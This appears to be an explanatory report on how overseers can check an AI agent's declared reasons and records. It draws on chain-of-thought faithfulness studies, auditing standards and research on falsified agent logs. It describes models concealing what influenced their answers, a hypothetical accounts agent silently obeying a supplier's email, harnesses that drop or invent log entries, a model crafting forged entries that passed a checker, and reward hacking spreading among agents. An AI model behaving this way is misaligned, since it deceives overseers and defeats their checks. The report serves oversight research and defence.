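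Those models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Later "reasoning models" were trained to write a long trace before answering, which might have made their traces more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When the models used a hint, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. The researchers limited their conclusion to tasks like theirs, which a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

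Other researchers have since tested R1 and found very different rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a professor cue like Young's. Cornish and Rogers used logic puzzles with an added "dev note" that gave (A) as the correct answer.

| Test of DeepSeek R1 | Cue | Share of influenced answers where R1 acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of hint | 39% |
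| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young | Five kinds of text cue, worded more explicitly | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | A developer's note with the wrong answer | 97% (30 of 31) |

The wording of the cue and the choice of judge probably each explain part of this range. In Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), Claude 3 Opus gave R1's traces a score close to the original 39%, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same traces much more faithful. Nobody has labels that would show which judge is right. A company that reads "75% faithful" in a model's documentation should therefore ask which cues and which judge the testers used.

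All 30 models in the Redwood report, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. This contradicts Anthropic's statement, in the documentation for some recent models, that these tests no longer work because the models have stopped using the hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. An automated research system ran the report's experiments to a human's design, and the human author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

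### Influences that agree with the answer

Most cue tests count only the runs in which the model changed its answer, but Cornish and Rogers looked at every run. They gave R1 a set of 445 logic puzzles, which it solved almost perfectly without hints, and added the developer's note to each. The note was wrong for 299 puzzles and right for 146.

R1 acknowledged the note in 283 of the 299 puzzles where the note was wrong (94.6%), but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right (1.4%). The simplest explanation is that when the note was right, R1 worked out the answer without using it, in which case leaving the note out of the trace was accurate. Cornish and Rogers reply that R1 would still have had to decide to ignore the note, and that a faithful trace would include this decision. That standard seems too strict, since no useful explanation lists everything that made no difference.

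Their better evidence is that the helpful note seems to have changed how R1 worked. Without any note, R1 rechecked its reasoning or looked for alternative solutions in about 62% of the puzzles whose answer was (A). With a note confirming (A), it did so in 45%, though it almost never mentioned the note. When the note was wrong, R1 rechecked in 99.7% of cases. These figures count what R1 wrote about rechecking, which may not correspond to any checking inside the model.

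The Redwood report describes a similar pattern in all 30 models. They were more likely to acknowledge a hint they had followed when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap comes from models that would have found the right answer anyway on a second attempt. Excluding every question that a model solved unaided in any of five more attempts reduced the median gap to 19 points, but every model still showed a gap.

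Traces from successful runs may therefore not show an overseer what the agent relies on. Suppose suppliers' emails always give the correct order number for each invoice. The accounts agent may start relying on the emails instead of checking the orders, without mentioning the emails in its reasons. Those reasons would look fine for months, and the overseer would find out only when a supplier sent a false order number.

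### Contradictory reasons without a planted cue

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions with no planted cue. This addresses the possible objection that nobody plants professors' opinions in real work. Each pair asked the same thing in both directions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A, so exactly one answer should be yes.

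Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, but now gave the reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of the answers might find its argument convincing.

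Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general tendency to answer yes or no on that kind of question. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. The rates are low partly because the standard excludes milder inconsistencies. Reversing a question may also change which facts a model recalls, so its stated reasoning could be real but based on different facts. The researchers think the pattern is too systematic for that to be the whole explanation, but they haven't established the cause.

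This test suits overseers because it needs only pairs of cases that should get consistent treatment. An overseer could give the accounts agent two invoices from different suppliers, each differing from its order by $6. If the agent calls one difference "rounding" and the other "an exception over the $5 limit", at least one of those reasons is incomplete.

### When an incomplete trace is still useful

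Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a trace can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a model's internal computation doesn't convert neatly into a step-by-step story. An overseer can also assess monitorability instead of faithfulness, which means checking whether an observer can detect a particular behaviour from what the model writes and does. An observer could still detect that behaviour from a trace that omits a great deal.

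The evaluation group METR tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models maths problems too hard for them to solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly. Others needed work, such as an email containing a puzzle and a note that the answer was the puzzle's solution plus 4.

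METR first measured whether a model could work out each clue without writing anything. In 21,272 runs with clues that needed written steps, it found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. For this count, METR treated a trace as faithful if it showed the main steps, even if the model never acknowledged that they came from a clue. When METR required an explicit acknowledgement, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

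METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It detected about 99% even for the simplest clues, which models often failed to acknowledge. A trace that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks suspicious even if it doesn't mention a clue.

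If such a detector worked equally well on an accounts agent that departs from its task in 2% of runs, it would flag about 199 of the 200 bad runs in 10,000 and wrongly flag about 372 good ones. A flag would raise the chance of a departure from 2% to about 35%, and a clean reading would lower it to about 0.015%. A clean reading would therefore be far more informative than a benign declaration, which lowered the chance only to 1.92% in the earlier example.

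An overseer shouldn't expect those figures in practice, though. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues. Solving a maths problem also looks very different from decoding a clue, while a good reconciliation and a slightly biased one may look almost identical.

OpenAI researchers measured monitorability across more models and behaviours in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that they found most current frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. In its own experiments on school-level maths, correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. So an overseer who confirms that the exceptions list is right can't assume that the steps behind it were sound.

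### Influences that need no written step

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that an overseer can't always trust the trace, even when a task is too hard to do without one, though METR's results might suggest otherwise. They gave models difficult medical diagnoses and other classification tasks, removed one fact at a time, and measured how much the answers changed.

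Their measure, which they share with the OpenAI researchers, also works for the accounts agent. Suppose the agent leaves out invoice 2041 in 60 of 100 runs with the supplier's email in its mailbox, and in 15 of 100 runs without it. Without the email's influence, we would expect only about 15 omissions, so the email was responsible for at least 45 of the 60:

minimum share influenced = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75

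Suppose the model gives the email as a reason in only 6 of those 60 traces, or 10%. Dividing 0.10 by 0.75 gives a monitorability score of about 0.13. A score of 1 means that the model acknowledges the influence at least as often as the 0.75 minimum. A model could get a perfect score by claiming that everything influenced it, so a high score is less informative than a low one.

The main results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On thyroid diagnoses that it almost never got right without a reasoning trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never listed either as a factor, though they sometimes included it among the patient's details.

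The model might have reasoned without these facts and used them only when choosing its answer. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without one of the facts, inserted the fact into the question at the point where the model had settled on its answer, and asked for the answer again. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So the facts affected the answer mostly by changing the reasoning, though the model still didn't mention them.

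These results are compatible with METR's. METR's models had to write to decode the clue, so the clue appeared in the text. The thyroid model had to write to reach a diagnosis, but it could take the patient's sex into account without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become reliable when the influence itself requires enough consecutive reasoning steps. They haven't tested this, and their largest model had only 31 billion parameters.

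If this is right, the accounts agent's trace should be fairly good evidence about elaborate schemes. To redirect a payment, the agent might have to find the supplier's record, work out which approvals apply, and change several fields in the right order, and it would probably plan these steps in writing. The trace would be poor evidence about a slight leniency towards a familiar supplier, because that needs no planning. Over a few thousand invoices, such leniency could still cost the company a lot.

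The experiment also can't show why the agent left out invoice 2041 in a particular run. At least 45 of the 60 omissions depended on the email, but the counts don't show which ones.

### What the overseer gets to read

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access to a model's reasoning. The examples here are invented.

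| Level | What the overseer sees | In the accounts run |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | The numbers inside the model as it works | The model's internal state as it reads the supplier's email |
| II. Raw trace | Everything the model writes before answering | "Supplier wants 2041 left out. Looks like 2038 anyway. Skip it." |
| III. Processed trace | A summary or filtered version | "Compared invoices 2038 and 2041 and found a match." |
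| IV. User-facing explanation | What appears in the interface or report | "I left out 2041 because it is a duplicate." |

Each step down the table can remove information or add distortions. In this example, the summary contains no false statement, but it leaves out the supplier's request. A declaration of intent belongs at the fourth level because the agent writes it for someone else to read.

Young's experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the raw trace the final answer can omit. A search for words linked to each cue found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the explanation could be more innocent, since picking one of four options doesn't require a model to say where its answer came from. Either way, anyone reading only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

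This matters more now because many developers no longer release raw traces. According to the Redwood report, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested provide only summaries. When a summary from GPT-5.6 doesn't mention a hint, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out.

Evidence from inside the model could avoid this problem. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise something, such as the use of a hint, from a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that probes could predict whether a model would use a hint before the model had written a word. These probes performed as well as another model that read the entire trace, and probes applied after the trace did better still.

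However, a probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and a company that rents a model from a provider usually doesn't have that access. A probe can also show that the model represents something without proving that the representation caused its answer.

### Why one kind of evidence can't stand in for another

Li and colleagues separate four properties that people often run together:

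- visibility: whether the overseer can see any reasoning at all;
- mechanistic faithfulness: whether the reasoning reflects the computation that produced the output;
- behavioural monitorability: whether a particular monitor can detect a particular behaviour better than a simple baseline;
- mechanistic localizability: whether researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour.

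Being able to read a model's written reasoning doesn't establish that the stated reasons are the real ones, but researchers often treat it as if it did. Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, the share was 16 of 42.

Li and colleagues report two case studies in which evidence for one property did not establish another. In one, a 14-billion-parameter model checked computer code for security flaws. Removing a component of its internal activity linked to spotting flaws changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random components changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the reasoning had a real internal basis, although the difference was only borderline significant.

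Three OpenAI models then served as a jury. They were given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and classified each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury agreed with the human label in 25 of 59 cases (42%). Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. The jury rated 12 of the 16 incorrect analyses too highly, including one that claimed a security flaw based on a misunderstanding of where the computer stops reading a piece of text.

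The jury had everything it needed to judge the analyses and still got them wrong, so its failure doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the same material. The 0.42 probably understates how well the jury would do on ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately included many that a monitor had misjudged. But an overseer who has a model read the accounts agent's reasons should test that model too, because it may accept any coherent explanation.

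In the other case study, the cue was an answer attributed to a professor. A monitor correctly identified whether the cue had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases, but so did a rule that ignored the trace and only checked whether the model had given the professor's answer. Seven attempts to locate the cue's influence inside the model failed. Despite the monitor's accuracy, it was still unclear whether the traces were faithful.

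### The licensing statement

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning attach a *licensing statement* setting out what the evidence entitles them to conclude. The statement lists the property claimed, the claimant's level of access, and each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict. The claimant marks each link as tested and supported, tested and unsupported, or assumed. An inconclusive test counts as unsupported. A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported, conditionally licensed if some are assumed but none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

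Suppose the accounts agent's overseer wants to record that the agent left out invoice 2041 because it was a duplicate, and has access only to summaries. The statement might contain these links, with invented results:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the summary | Removing the supplier's email changed many decisions, but the summaries rarely mentioned it | Tested, unsupported |
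| From the stated reason to the action | Nobody has changed invoice 2038 so that the two no longer match | Assumed |
| From the summary and action to the monitor | A reviewing model identified wrongly omitted invoices in 46 of 50 test cases, against 25 for guessing | Tested, supported |

The overseer may use the reviewing model to flag omitted invoices in similar cases. Nobody has yet tested whether the omission depended on the duplicate, so the overseer must not record "duplicate" as a faithful account of why the agent acted.

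The format's main benefit is probably that it makes people write down their assumptions. But it doesn't specify how much evidence a link needs. In their own example, Li and colleagues marked the monitor as supported on the basis of the 22 cases, although the rule that ignored the trace did just as well. They don't test whether the statements improve anyone's decisions.

### Testing a declared reason

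The biggest risk with a declared reason is that it leaves something out. A reason such as "Duplicate of 2038" can be true, relevant and easy to confirm, yet omit the email that made the agent act. Checking the stated reason more carefully won't reveal the email. Auditors find unrecorded debts by looking beyond the recorded ones, and the overseer similarly has to start from everything the agent read before it decided, including emails, attachments and its own old notes, and identify anything that should not have affected the decision.

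If the raw trace is available, the overseer should read it before the declaration or the summary. A mention of the email in the trace is good evidence that the agent at least noticed it. The absence of a mention is weak evidence that the email had no effect, and weaker still if only a summary is available.

Plausibility adds little, because language models are good at writing plausible reasons for almost anything. To test the declared reason, the overseer has to change the fact it cites and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Here, that means altering invoice 2038 so that 2041 is no longer a duplicate, as well as removing the supplier's email. The overseer should also make both changes together, because either fact might be enough by itself. Suppose another agent produced these results:

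| | Invoice is a duplicate | Invoice is not a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email present | Left out in 96% of runs | Left out in 94% |
| Supplier's email removed | Left out in 95% | Left out in 3% |

Removing the email alone makes almost no difference, so an overseer who stopped there would conclude that the agent had ignored it. The stated reason would also pass a fact check, and it is enough on its own to make the agent leave the invoice out. But the top right cell shows that the agent will also leave out a genuine invoice when a supplier asks it to, and the company would probably want to know that before April's invoices arrive.

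## Checking the declaration against records the agent does not write

Rerunning the accounts agent with one fact changed can show what influences its decisions in general, but the overseer needs records of the 3 April run to find out what it did that day. The harness writes one record, and the mail server and the ledger's database write others. Those others are better evidence as long as the agent and its harness can't edit them.

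### Checking in both directions

Auditors compare a company's books with outside documents in two directions. In *vouching*, they start from an entry in the books and look for the document behind it, to test whether the recorded event happened (occurrence). In *tracing*, they start from the outside documents and look for matching entries, to test whether the books leave anything out (completeness). AUASB's *ASA 330* describes the same two starting points.

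The agent had declared that it would email nobody except the controller. Suppose the harness's log lists two emails to the controller, the exceptions list and a correction. The mail server's log also lists two emails, but one is the exceptions list and the other went to a supplier. An overseer who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. Vouching would reveal that the correction was never sent, and tracing would reveal the email to the supplier, which breaks the declaration.

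An outside log can also be evidence that something didn't happen. In an example from ASA 330, employees have access to a system they shouldn't be able to use. If they can't change the log of who used it, the auditor can inspect that log for evidence that they never used the system. Similarly, if the accounts agent had permission to edit bank details, the database's log of edits can show whether it made any, provided the log covers every edit and the agent can't change it.

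### Asking a third party directly

Auditors can also ask someone outside the company. ISA 505 defines an *external confirmation* as a direct written response to the auditor from a third party, such as a bank confirming a balance, so an oral answer alone doesn't count.

*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2018), issued by the Irish regulator IAASA, requires the auditor to keep control of confirmation requests and replies. The auditor decides what to ask and whom, tests whether some or all of the addresses are valid, sends the requests, and has replies sent directly back. If managers refuse to let the auditor send a request, the auditor must ask why, seek evidence that the reason is valid, and consider whether the refusal points to fraud. A reply is less reliable if it arrives indirectly or seems to come from someone other than the intended person.

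Even an honest third party may confirm the figure in a request without checking it. The auditor can reduce this risk by leaving the figure blank for the third party to fill in, but fewer people answer such requests.

The American standard, PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), covers audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash that a third party holds, the auditor should either get a confirmation from the third party or directly access its information, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. If a reply goes to anyone other than the auditor, the auditor should ask the third party to resend it to the auditor. The auditor may send requests through an intermediary, unless the company could override the intermediary's protections against interception. The IAASB plans to revise ISA 505, with a final standard due in early 2028.

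The accounts agent's overseer could email the controller to ask, "How many March exceptions did you receive?" This is better than asking, "Did you receive nine exceptions?", because a busy controller may just say yes to that. The overseer should send the question from an account the agent can't use. If the agent also manages the controller's inbox, it could intercept the question or write the reply, so the overseer should check the mail server's log instead.

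### Wirecard and the control of the channel

Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, had told its auditor, EY, that a trustee held large sums for it at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check with the bank and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. OCBC later said that neither the trustee nor Wirecard had ever had an escrow account there, according to Fortune (2020).

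EY did receive confirmations from the trustee. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes one exchange in which the trustee's first response did not confirm €150 million that Wirecard had reported. Wirecard's head of accounting offered EY an explanation and said that a second confirmation would surely follow. The trustee sent one to Wirecard that day, confirming the money. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, testified in Munich that in later years he forged bank statements and balance confirmations in the trustee's name. The court is due to give its verdict on the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other defendants on 14 January, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

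In Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*, an EY auditor argues that auditing rules allowed the firm to rely on the trustees. The defence isn't absurd, since the trustee was formally a third party, but the bank was in a much better position to confirm whether the money existed. EY should have called the bank when it received, through Wirecard, a confirmation that had changed after Wirecard intervened.

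An overseer would make the same mistake by asking the accounts agent to download the mail server's log and pass it on.

### When the harness is the only writer

The harness is in a similar position to Wirecard, because everything passes through it and it also writes the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that was append-only but written by the framework itself.

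A language model made these judgements by reading the source code and citing a file and line for each one. A model from another company also found no such record and agreed on 15 of the 16 detailed verdicts. Human reviewers didn't check this particular finding. The survey excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code, which might keep better records.

A harness's record can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. If the accounts agent tried to email both the controller and a supplier in one reply, such a harness could lose the only evidence that the agent had tried to contact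 the supplier.

These gaps were uncommon. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. But nothing in the records showed which ones had gaps.

A harness can protect its log with a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. If someone later edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. But the harness can fingerprint a false entry just as easily as a true one. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding harness aider and made the harness falsify its log as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The signed entries of the Intent Declaration Primitive have the same limitation if the agent's own program writes and signs them.

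### What a careful reader notices

To test whether a skilled reader could still spot a false record from its contents, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks and asked three models to read the resulting records. Each model had to name the fault the agent had been fixing, quote the evidence for its answer, and state whether that evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words. A program then checked where each quotation came from.

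In a separate test, the researchers made one change to each of 115 records, either removing an item, altering one or adding something that never happened. The changes were careful enough that a strong model comparing the original and altered copies side by side could identify the altered one no better than chance. The readers saw only one copy at a time.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
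|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault correctly | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Evidence that went beyond the agent's words | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| The reader's own estimate of that share | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Called an altered record altered | 49% | 85% | 49% |
| Called an unaltered record altered | 5% | 42% | 20% |

The models were good at finding faults, but when they had only the final code to read, they named the fault in 17% of runs or fewer. They also overrated how well their evidence was corroborated, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points, even under a lenient standard that counted tool output the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, partly because the researchers supplied just two such items, which were the failing test's output at the start and the code changes at the end.

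None of the models detected alterations reliably. Gemini detected the most, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. Sonnet was best at distinguishing altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. If 2% of an agent's records were false in this way, a record that Sonnet did not flag would still have about a 1.1% chance of being false. When three people judged each record by majority vote, they caught 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered records.

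Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and an even larger share of the honest ones, 11 of 14. Invented sentences were easier to detect, at least when the researchers asked about faithfulness. Sonnet flagged all 14 records containing one. When the researchers asked only what had happened, Sonnet quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

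An overseer who has a model review the accounts agent's log should first label each entry with its writer, rather than ask the model how well the log supports its conclusions.

### A second record of the run

A harness has to call the model and act on something outside itself, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points. One logged every message between the harness and the model, and the other logged the programs that started and the files that changed. Together these logs formed an independent record that the harness couldn't write to. A program then compared the harness's own record with the independent one in both directions, much like vouching and tracing. Anything only in the harness's record was an addition or a change, and anything only in the independent record was an omission.

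| Test | Alterations caught | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records that aider falsified as it ran | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| First set of runs, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| New runs of three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
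| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The program needs exemptions for text that a harness can legitimately write itself. With only the exemptions named in advance, it raised 37 false alarms on the held-out records. Most of these occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model and so doesn't appear in the recorded messages. Extra exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but that figure is too favourable because the researchers wrote some of them after reading these records.

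The 84 records are a fairer test, because Dai and colleagues finalized every rule before the runs began. The program reported omissions in 15 of these records, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had dropped real tool calls. Even if the true false-alarm rate were about 3.5%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 84 records (0.965^84 ≈ 0.05), and that rate would matter to a company with thousands of runs a month.

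The researchers also tried to defeat the program. They gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the independent record, and asked it to add false entries that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with newly written text succeeded, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence elsewhere in the record passed, because the program checked only that the sentence had appeared somewhere. After a one-line change that counted each genuine sentence only once, the model failed in 50 further attempts. The stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, though.

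Whoever runs the recorders could still rewrite the independent record. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the record exactly. An overseer who doesn't trust the company running the agent could ask for the same copies.

A harness could also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers intercepted a test result and changed "failed" to "passed" before it reached the model or the harness's record, so the message log was false too. The other recorder had stored the program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. That recorder didn't store the program's full output, so it could have missed a change that left the exit code alone.

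For the accounts agent, the equivalent records would be a log of the messages to and from the model, the mail server's log, and a database log with the old and new value of every changed field. Similar results seem plausible for that agent, but the experiments covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Better records still leave the question of when they are complete enough to settle a claim. Zhao gives three possible verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind followed a policy:

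- contradicted: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy;
- supported: the records cover every relevant action, and each one complied;
- undecidable: neither of these is true, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

In the worked example, which is hypothetical, a firm uses an agent to summarize and email documents and states that "a person approves every external email". To make this claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve each email beforehand through an authorization server, the system that issues permissions. The approval must name the recipient and include the attachment's fingerprint, though one approval may cover several documents.

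The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs approvals, and the mail gateway logs every external delivery. Zhao then varies which records the auditor has.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email anyone and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came first | This email complied |
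| C | A second email has a "confirm" click in the agent's chat window, but the complete approval log has no approval for it | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | A third email has no recorded approval, but the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

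In both C and D, the auditor can't find an approval. In C, the approval log is complete, so the missing entry means nobody gave approval. In D, someone may have given it during the lost hour. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but not as a breach of the email policy.

State E poses the same problem as aider's falsified records. The signature shows that the three entries are the ones the agent's software signed, not that there were only three emails. The extra email may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account. A separate mail account for the agent would have shown which of them sent it.

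### Why an agent's own log cannot support "every"

Zhao proves that if only the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes the records, they can never support a claim that every action complied. The proof assumes that the rule used to judge the records must never give a wrong verdict.

1. Imagine a first version of March in which the agent sent two emails, both with approval, and logged both.
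2. In a second version, it sent the same two emails and a third without approval, and logged only the first two.
3. The log is identical in both versions, so a rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
5. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

Signing the log doesn't help, because the same two entries would have the same valid signatures in both versions. Having an outsider keep a copy of the signed entries doesn't help either, because the third email was never logged.

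A similar argument applies to approvals. If only the agent's log records that a person approved the recipient, the records could be the same even if nobody had. The overseer therefore needs records of both the email and the approval that are separate from the agent's log.

The proof assumes that the agent's log may omit actions but never includes one that didn't happen. Dai and colleagues' falsified runs show that a harness can also invent entries. Without the assumption, the agent's log still can't show which of the two versions of March happened. Contradictions become less certain, though, because a violation that appears only in the agent's log might not have happened. In state C, the gateway's record of the delivery removes most of that doubt.

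The result also concerns certainty, and most overseers can accept some risk. A harness's log is reasonable evidence of ordinary work if the harness rarely drops entries. But an agent or harness that hides its violations will leave out exactly the entries the overseer needs, so a low rate of accidental omissions does little to rule out deliberate ones.

### One exception is enough to refute

The verdicts are asymmetric because the firm claimed that every email had approval, so a single unapproved email makes the claim false. If the gateway recorded 600 emails in March and the auditor has proof that one lacked approval, the lost records of the other 599 can't change that verdict.

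To support the claim, the auditor has to account for all 600 deliveries and know that no email could leave without passing through the gateway. If the agent could send files through a personal webmail account, the claim would be unsupported even if the 600 deliveries matched 600 approvals exactly.

Checking a sample doesn't avoid this. Suppose the auditor picks 30 of the 600 emails at random and all 30 had approval. If only one of the 600 lacked approval, the sample would miss it 95% of the time. The sample is reasonable evidence that more than 90% of the emails complied, which may be all the overseer needs, but the firm made a different claim. Financial auditors usually seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no significant misstatement. Zhao deliberately leaves sampling and significance out of the model.

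The accounts agent's promise to change only the match status of March invoices is also a claim about every action it takes. One database log entry showing that the agent changed a supplier's bank details would refute the claim. To support the claim, the overseer needs a log of every change to the ledger and has to confirm that the agent could not have changed the ledger without being logged.

### Another agent as a witness

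Many companies now have one agent check another's work. Whether the check corroborates the first agent's declaration depends on what the second agent can see that the first doesn't control.

Suppose the accounts agent asks a helper agent to check the delivery records. The helper opens 200 of the 340 records and replies, "All deliveries checked." The accounts agent copies that sentence into its final report. The overseer now has the same claim from two agents, but the accounts agent only repeated the helper, and nobody compared the claim with the warehouse's records.

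The log may not show that a second agent was involved. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which one agent delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service through a third-party tool. The log includes the call but not the delegation. An auditor could easily mistake a relayed claim for a separate observation, or blame the wrong agent for the result.

An overseer needs a second record from a source other than the harness, and a reviewing agent that reads only the harness's log doesn't provide one. Dai and colleagues tested models from three companies, and all of the models overrated their evidence. In the main runs, even giving them the independent record barely changed how often they named the fault. It also did little to raise the share of their evidence that was corroborated, because most of what they quoted from that record was the agent's own words. The mechanical comparison,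 rather than the models, caught the alterations.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from each other. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid measured cheating on tasks, not false testimony about colleagues, but if the accounts agent and its reviewer can read each other's work, their failures may not be independent.

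Under AS 2310, auditors should consider what they know about a third party's motives and objectivity before asking it to confirm something. An overseer should consider the same things about a reviewing agent, including whether it uses the same model as the accounts agent and whether the developer rewards both for finishing quickly. Using a different model for the reviewer helps, but giving it separate access to the records matters more. If the reviewer can query the mail server directly, it can point the overseer to the entry for an email that went to a supplier. The overseer can then check that entry rather than trust either agent about it.

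### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. After a July 2026 amendment, according to Zhao, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only reconciles invoices probably falls outside both groups, although this depends on how the company uses it.

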